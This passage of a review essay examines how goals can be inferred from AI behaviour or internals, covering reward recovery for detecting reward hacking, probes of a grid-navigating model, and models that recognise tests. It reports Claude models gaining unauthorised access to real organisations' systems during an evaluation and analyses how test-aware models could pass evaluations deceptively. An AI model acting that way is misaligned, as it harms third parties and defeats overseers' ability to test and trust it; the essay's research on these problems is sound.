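Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a hand that only four tens can beat, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be judging by the cards, which make it unlikely that Bob can beat her. Or she may want Bob to win because she hopes to seduce him, and be judging by his confidence, which suggests that he will. The two rewards are opposites, but both explain the call. Most people would conclude which one she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only because they assume that she then acts in her own interest. Armstrong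 and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative. People often agree about what others want, so they must share such assumptions, and they can't have learned them from observation alone.

All compatible pairs imply the same actions, so the choice between them doesn't affect predictions about an unchanged policy. It matters when developers improve the policy. With a better planner, a coin collector that wants coins would collect more of them, while one that hates coins but plans incompetently would start to avoid them. Even complete knowledge of the present policy therefore isn't enough to predict what its successor would do. The policy's training history can help. Training on a reward for coins could easily produce a policy that wants coins, but it would be a strange coincidence if it produced both a dislike of coins and a reliable tendency to do the opposite of what the policy wants.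 This is a good reason to reject the coin hater, but it comes from how the policy was made, not from its behaviour.

A roughly correct assumption about the planner can also lead to a wrong goal. Skalse and Abate argue that no realistic model of an actor will be free of error. Most models assume that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, and much evidence contradicts both assumptions. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which errors in the model caused large errors in the inferred reward, though improving the model made the inferred reward more accurate. A mistake about which options the actor had can be catastrophic. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works out which departures from each standard model are harmless.

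### Recovering rewards from language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward learned from people's judgements shapes the model's answers. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that this learned reward is opaque and suggests using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the objectives behind it.

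*IR³* (2026) attempts this by comparing a model before and after such training. It assumes that for each prompt x and answer τ,

new probability of τ = old probability of τ × exp(R(x, τ)/β) ÷ Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose training raises the share of polite answers to a prompt from 20% to 60% and lowers the share of rude ones from 80% to 40%. Polite answers have become 3 times as common and rude ones half as common, so the reward for politeness must be higher by β × log 6, or about 1.8β.

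Language models can produce too many possible answers for Z(x) to be calculated. The method therefore mixes one answer from the trained model with several from the original model, and trains a separate network to identify the trained model's answer. Z(x) and the original model's probabilities cancel, so the network's scores can be used as rewards. If there are two answers, one polite and one rude, the probability that the polite one came from the trained model is 6/7.

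Treating a whole answer as a single choice avoids the ambiguity from potential shaping, but leaves another. Adding the same number to the rewards for all answers to one prompt doesn't change the model's behaviour. We can therefore use the recovered reward to compare answers to the same prompt, but not to tell which prompts the model would prefer to receive. *IR³* aims to detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its training reward, and doesn't need the exact training reward to do so.

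The more serious problem is that the formula fits almost any change in behaviour, whatever caused it. If training accidentally made the model repeat itself, the method would find a reward for repetition. This is the triviality result applied to the difference between two policies. The network has some protection against this because it has to score unseen answers. If it can still identify the trained model's answers on new kinds of prompt, it has found a pattern that generalises, though the pattern may be an acquired habit rather than a goal.

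*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the recovered reward easier to inspect by writing it as computer code. A language model proposes reward programs, and an evolutionary search repeatedly improves those that best explain an expert's behaviour. In simulated robot control, grid worlds with written instructions and tasks on Android phones, the method found highly accurate rewards, and policies trained on them performed well. The researchers could check these rewards against the known rewards for the experts' tasks, but nobody has a known reward to check against when inferring the goals that a language model itself acquires in training.

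## What behaviour may leave out

Pursuing a goal may involve something other than behaviour. If so, an observer using the criteria would miss it, even one who knew what a policy would do in every situation and calculated every score correctly.

Shimi argued in 2020 that how goal-directed a system is depends only on its complete behaviour, not on what is inside it. He reasoned that people ask about goal-directedness to predict whether an AI system will be safe and competitive, and that both depend only on what the system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two systems that behaved identically could be equally safe but differ in how goal-directed they were.

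Richard Ngo replied with an analogy to anger. Anger helps us predict whether someone will start a fight, but it doesn't fully determine whether they will. Two equally angry people may behave differently because one of them is tired and goes to bed. Anger also involves things that a behavioural definition would probably miss, such as fantasies about punching people. Shimi conceded that his argument probably failed, but kept its conclusion. If someone would act exactly the same way in every situation whether their anger was real or pretended, the difference doesn't matter to anyone who only wants to know whether they will throw a punch.

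Another commenter thought Shimi had the causation backwards, since goals cause behaviour. The commenter added that a theory of goals should cover people too, because alignment research aims to build AI that does what people want. A completely paralysed person who badly wants a glass of water does nothing in every situation, like a stone, so no behavioural criterion could tell the two apart. Wanting something therefore can't just be a matter of behaving in a certain way. Shimi's claim is easier to defend if it only concerns what matters for predicting an AI system's actions.

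His restatement of August 2021, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, is closer to that version. In it, Shimi asks what range of behaviours is typical of goal-directed systems, and allows any evidence about whether a particular system's behaviour falls within that range. He thinks examining a system's internal structure is probably the only practical way to find out what it will do, though its training data and learning algorithm can help too. He expects a clearer account of the range to be useful even if goal-directedness is defined by structure, because such a definition would still imply something about behaviour.

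### Definitions based on what happens inside

Ngo proposed six traits that together make a system goal-directed. Each is a matter of degree, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another.

| Trait | What the system does | What lacking it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and affects it | A physics model that represents everything except itself |
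| Planning | Considers many courses of action, including long ones | A question-answering system that only considers ways to divide up the question |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | A person who keeps a promise whatever the result |
| Scale | Responds to effects that are far away or far in the future | A system that ignores long-term effects |
| Coherence | Works as a whole towards the plan it judges best | A person torn between conflicting desires |
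| Flexibility | Adapts its plan when circumstances change | A system that makes one plan and can't revise it |

A calculator probably has none of these traits. A satnav is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams.

Ngo argues that observers need to look at cognition because real systems pursue their goals imperfectly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues inferred goals from imperfect behaviour, but only by assuming how the actor plans. Because that is an assumption about cognition, their success partly supports Ngo's argument.

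Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, suggested a definition of goal-directedness that he thinks most people start with. Its model case is a system that explicitly represents a way the world could be, considers a range of plans, judges how well each would bring that about, and acts on one of them. Other systems are goal-directed if they resemble this one in relevant ways. Shimi thought this sounded like Dennett's intentional stance, and Kokotajlo largely agreed. But for Dennett, the only relevant resemblance is that treating the system as rational predicts its behaviour, whereas Kokotajlo's definition also allows resemblances in internal structure to count.

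It is hard to say what counts as an explicit representation. Ngo asks what, if anything, is explicitly represented in a human brain. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice whose brains seem to track progress through a task, and conclude that the mice needn't represent the goal itself to reach it. If that is right, such a mouse differs in an important way from Kokotajlo's model case, and the definition gives no rule for deciding whether the remaining resemblance is enough.

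*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if its workings can be separated into a fairly compact goal and a process that optimises for it. The essay draws an analogy with finite automata, simple machines that accept or reject strings of symbols. A nondeterministic machine can follow several possibilities at once, while a deterministic one follows a single path. Every nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent, but it may need far more internal states. To check whether the twentieth symbol from the end is a 1, for example, a nondeterministic machine needs 21 states and a deterministic one needs about a million. Someone who sees only which strings a machine accepts can't be certain which kind it is, but they can tell which kind would be simpler.

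The essay conjectures that something similar holds for goals. A system that reliably achieves complicated goals in varied enough environments would probably contain an explicit goal and a process that optimises for it, because the alternatives would be unwieldy.

### A lookup table that matches a planner

Suppose a planner navigates grids by searching for the shortest route, and a lookup table lists the planner's move for every possible grid and position. *Behavior versus structure*, a page about the theory of AI agents, treats behaviour as a mathematical function, a set of inputs paired with outputs. The planner and the table behave identically in that sense.

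The criteria in the earlier sections would give the planner and the table the same scores. Their simplicity scores would match because K is the length of the shortest program that produces the right outputs, however long the table itself is. But on Ngo's and Kokotajlo's accounts, only the planner is clearly goal-directed, because the table doesn't consider alternatives or evaluate outcomes.

The table is as dangerous as the planner, because if the planner would disable an off switch to reach the exit, the table contains an entry for doing the same. So the example supports Shimi's view as long as we only want to predict harm from a fixed system.

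Ngo answers that no such table could exist for a generally intelligent system, and that arguments from infinite tables mislead us about finite ones. He compares the example to telling a rocket engineer that a concept of length is no good unless it works near the speed of light. The size of such a table supports him, since a 15 by 15 grid in which any square can be open or a wall has about 7 × 10^71 combinations of walls, position and target, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth.

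Small tables are possible, however. A 3 by 3 grid has only about 9,000 combinations, so a table could match a planner in all of them. On a 4 by 4 grid, the planner would still work but the table would have no entry. If we know whether a system contains a planner or a table, we can therefore predict what it will do outside the environments we have considered. Ngo makes a similar point about AlphaGo, which normally searches through possible continuations but can also play well using a network alone. It would be difficult to tell the two methods apart by watching games, but knowing which one AlphaGo is using helps predict its moves in new positions.

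*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* gives an example of two maze-solvers that behave the same but work differently, one using good rules of thumb and the other a systematic search. Shimi replied that they would behave the same only in the mazes used for training or testing.

But a system's complete behaviour leaves out how the system responds to changes in itself. If a developer replaces "exit" with "coin" in the planner's goal, its moves change to suit the new goal in every grid. To give the table the same goal, the developer has to rewrite its entries one by one. A developer who wants to correct a system's goal needs to know which kind of system it is, but even a complete list of its inputs and outputs doesn't contain that information. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes tests that intervene on a system to find out whether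 it stores and stabilises information about a goal or only appears to. The planner should pass such a test, but the table probably wouldn't.

### Far-sightedness

Shimi's four numbers don't measure far-sightedness, one of the five tests. Far-sightedness matters for safety because a system that doesn't care about what happens later has little reason to accumulate resources, or to behave well until its developers release it.

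*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* deliberately leaves out this test. It describes far-sighted systems as more dangerous than near-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, because the difference in mechanism may be "as small as a single discount parameter". Suppose a planner can choose between a reward of 1 now and 10 after twenty steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 1.22 now, so the planner waits. With a factor of 0.85, it is worth only 0.39, so a planner with the same goal and search procedure takes the smaller reward.

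Shimi replied that he sees far-sightedness more as a property of internal structure than of behaviour, and would expect a system with an explicit goal and optimiser to have some of it. Behaviour can still provide evidence, because an observer could lengthen the delay until the policy stops waiting. A planner with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait for up to 21 steps, and one with a factor of 0.85 for up to 14. These limits depend on the size of the rewards. If the later reward were 100, the more patient planner would wait for up to 43 steps. A fifth number for far-sightedness would therefore need a standard reward, and it isn't obvious how to choose one for a policy whose goal is unknown.

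Observers can also easily mistake a long-term effect for a long-term aim. A squirrel that buries nuts benefits months later, even if it never thinks about winter. Ngo points out that humans came to dominate the world without anyone planning centuries ahead, because many people each invented a slightly better tool or explored a little further. To show that a policy is responding to a distant outcome, an observer has to change that outcome, give the policy a way to know about the change, and keep all nearer outcomes the same. Even this is difficult, because MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about means and ends implies that if the distant outcome depends on the policy only through some nearer one, the nearer one will predict the policy's choices at least as well.

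Treating far-sightedness separately seems right. A chess player who thinks only one move ahead may want to win as much as one who thinks ten moves ahead. But assessing how dangerous a system is would require knowing both how far ahead it looks and how strongly it pursues its goal.

### Judging a definition by arguments about risk

Commenting on a draft of the review, Shah questioned the purpose of the five tests. He agreed that the section on explainability described what people mean by goals, but he wanted a definition in order to understand AI risk, and he doubted that the resulting one would reveal much about it. He would choose whichever definition makes the argument for AI risk work best. Kokotajlo took a similar view and added that if no definition makes the standard arguments work, the arguments are wrong.

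Shimi agreed that the final aim was to assess those arguments, but he thought it would be extremely hard to show that they fail under every possible definition. He preferred to make the ordinary idea precise and then see whether the arguments hold. If they fail for definitions close to what people usually mean, he would take that as strong evidence that they fail in general.

Shimi had also tried working backwards from arguments about goal-directed systems. One, by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, was that such systems would tend to improve themselves and become more rational. When Shimi looked for the property this argument relies on, he found only that goal-directed systems do things that help them reach their goals. He was already trying to define that idea, so the argument gave him nothing new. Ngo thought Shimi was wrong to look for one fundamental property. Ngo would instead ask which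 traits make a system dangerous, what kind of cognition produces them, and which of them developers could avoid without losing much capability. Shimi accepted that the two approaches were less distinct than he had supposed.

Shah's standard is useful only if it applies to the whole argument, which depends on two claims: that advanced AI will be goal-directed, and that goal-directed AI is dangerous. Both claims must be plausible under the same definition of "goal-directed". If it just means maximising some utility function, all AI is goal-directed, but nothing follows about danger. If it means pursuing one worldwide goal regardless of the consequences, the danger is clear, but it is doubtful that developers will build such a system.

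Jeremy Gillen distinguishes two easily confused meanings of goal-directedness. A system may pursue one fixed goal in all contexts, or it may be able to pursue goals capably while the context determines which, if any, it pursues. Language models that carry out whatever task a user gives them provide plenty of evidence that they can pursue goals, but much less evidence that they have a fixed one.

### Systems that recognise tests

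Shimi's thesis is about complete behaviour, which nobody observes. A policy's actions depend on its observations, so a test that exactly reproduced the observations of real use would also reproduce the policy's behaviour. Few tests are that realistic, and a system that can tell it is being tested may behave differently.

A commenter on *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* pointed out that a goal-directed system could temporarily behave in any way it was capable of in order to deceive people. Shimi answered that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. This defends the definition, because complete behaviour includes what the system does later, but it doesn't help testers, who need to identify the goal before the system acts on it. Shimi also wasn't sure that anyone could yet detect deception.

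Running more tests doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose a model either always behaves well or behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the second kind of model recognises every test, even a million good results don't change the odds between these possibilities. If it fails to recognise one test in 20, and always misbehaves in those, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 tests. If it fails to recognise one in 1,000, the chance is about 90%, and testers would need around 3,000 tests to bring it down to 5%.

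Some models have written in their reasoning that they suspected a test. That gives testers a warning, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of the models' motives in four incidents.

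The break-ins alone fit several motives. A model might have been sure that the targets were simulated, suspected that they were real but cared more about finishing the task, or wanted to cause damage. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned and concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to conceal their actions. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, called the incidents a worrying mix of flawed reasoning, harmful actions and weak safeguards.

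The lack of concealment is some evidence against the possibility that the models knew their operators would object and wanted to carry on regardless. It is less useful for distinguishing a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real from indifference to harm. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 unit to a model. If the model thinks there is a 1% chance that the target is real and counts real damage as a loss of 50, its expected loss is 0.5, so it goes ahead. A model that thinks the chance is 50% and counts the damage as a loss of only 1 has the same expected loss and also goes ahead. What the models wrote about their surroundings may help to distinguish these two cases, provided it reflects what drove their actions. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents,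 which could show whether the models were equally reckless at other times.

### Looking inside a model that navigates a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour and examines its internal activity. Mirroring or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the target, did not significantly change the model's performance. This suggests that the model was responding to the task and had no general bias, such as a preference for one side of the grid. But it made more mistakes on harder grids, and these could have come from either a poor picture of the grid or weak pursuit of the target.

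To distinguish these explanations, the researchers trained a probe, a small network that decodes information from the model's internal activity. Using activity from just before the model began to reason, the probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy, and up to 75.7% on 11 by 11 grids. A simpler, linear probe reached only 39.1% on grids of that size. The decoded maps were blurred, because the probe usually labelled the target's true square correctly but also labelled neighbouring squares as the target. Its best guess for the target was, on average, less than two squares from the true position.

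The researchers then checked whether the model's moves made sense on the decoded map. The last column gives the share of the model's mistakes that would have been optimal moves if that map had been accurate.

| Grid | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
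| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes fit the decoded map. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some of the matches may be due to chance. When there are few walls, about two of the four possible moves are usually optimal, so a map with the target in a random place would fit roughly half of all mistakes. The true grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does at every grid size. The researchers suggest this is because they reduced each blurred map to one position for the target and one for the model. Allowing several candidate positions made the maps fit better than the true grid, but it also makes more moves count as correct.

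Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. Using activity from after the model had reasoned, it predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 42% using activity from before the reasoning and 25% by chance. Using activity from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% by chance. This may be a sign of planning, but if the model encodes only that the target is far to the right, a probe could often correctly predict five moves to the right even if the model had no plan.

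It is hardest to show that the model uses what the probes find. The researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the target or the model was somewhere else. Its moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at the description of the grid or immediately before the move. Replacing every layer at the grid's description is close to showing the model a different grid, so it adds little to the behavioural evidence. Replacing single layers had no effect at the kind of position where the probes had found the map.

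These results therefore don't yet show the kind of goal that Kokotajlo describes, in which a representation of the target guides the choice of a plan. The prompt also supplied the target, so in Gillen's terms the study is about the model's ability to pursue a goal in a particular context and leaves open whether the model has any goal of its own.

### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system can't make goal-directedness objective either. Different systems may implement the same goal differently, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without representing cheese. They conclude that several ascriptions of a goal can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

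Even if a score describes only the relation between a system and a model of it, the score can still be objective. A cyclist's speed is 20 kilometres an hour relative to the road and zero relative to the bicycle, and both figures are matters of fact. Similarly, observers who agree on the model will get the same score.

If the yellow mouse will never meet anything yellow except cheese, "find cheese" and "find something yellow" predict the same behaviour. Observers can then choose either description, because the behaviour gives no reason to prefer one. As with the coin and the right-hand end, that choice can disappear if the environment changes so that the two goals predict different behaviour.

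Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. The first mouse sees the second walk away from the cheese and has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. That depends on what the second mouse thinks the first will do, which depends in turn on what the first thinks about the second. The calculations quickly become intractable, and existing measures avoid this by assuming that other agents' decisions don't affect the agent being measured. This is a serious practical limitation, especially for AI systems that interact with people and with one another. But it doesn't make the answer subjective, just as a chess position still has a best move when finding it is intractable.

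Biologists have faced the same question. Okasha describes how they adopted the word "teleonomy", coined in 1958, for a kind of goal-directedness in organisms that was meant to be both objective and scientifically important. He asks whether biologists who ascribe goals to organisms are reporting an objective fact, showing a human bias or using a helpful heuristic. The heuristic could be helpful because the organisms are in fact goal-directed. Expecting a salmon to head for its home stream saves a biologist effort, and it works because salmon do adjust their routes to get there.

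Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers make their assumptions clear. They would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without deciding what the systems intend. They recognise that the results would depend on how closely a simulation resembles real life. Realism is harder to achieve when systems recognise tests, and the Claude incidents show that a system's belief that it is in a simulation can itself encourage reckless behaviour. The proposal also doesn't entirely avoid ascribing goals, because a researcher can't measure persistence without saying what the system is persisting in.
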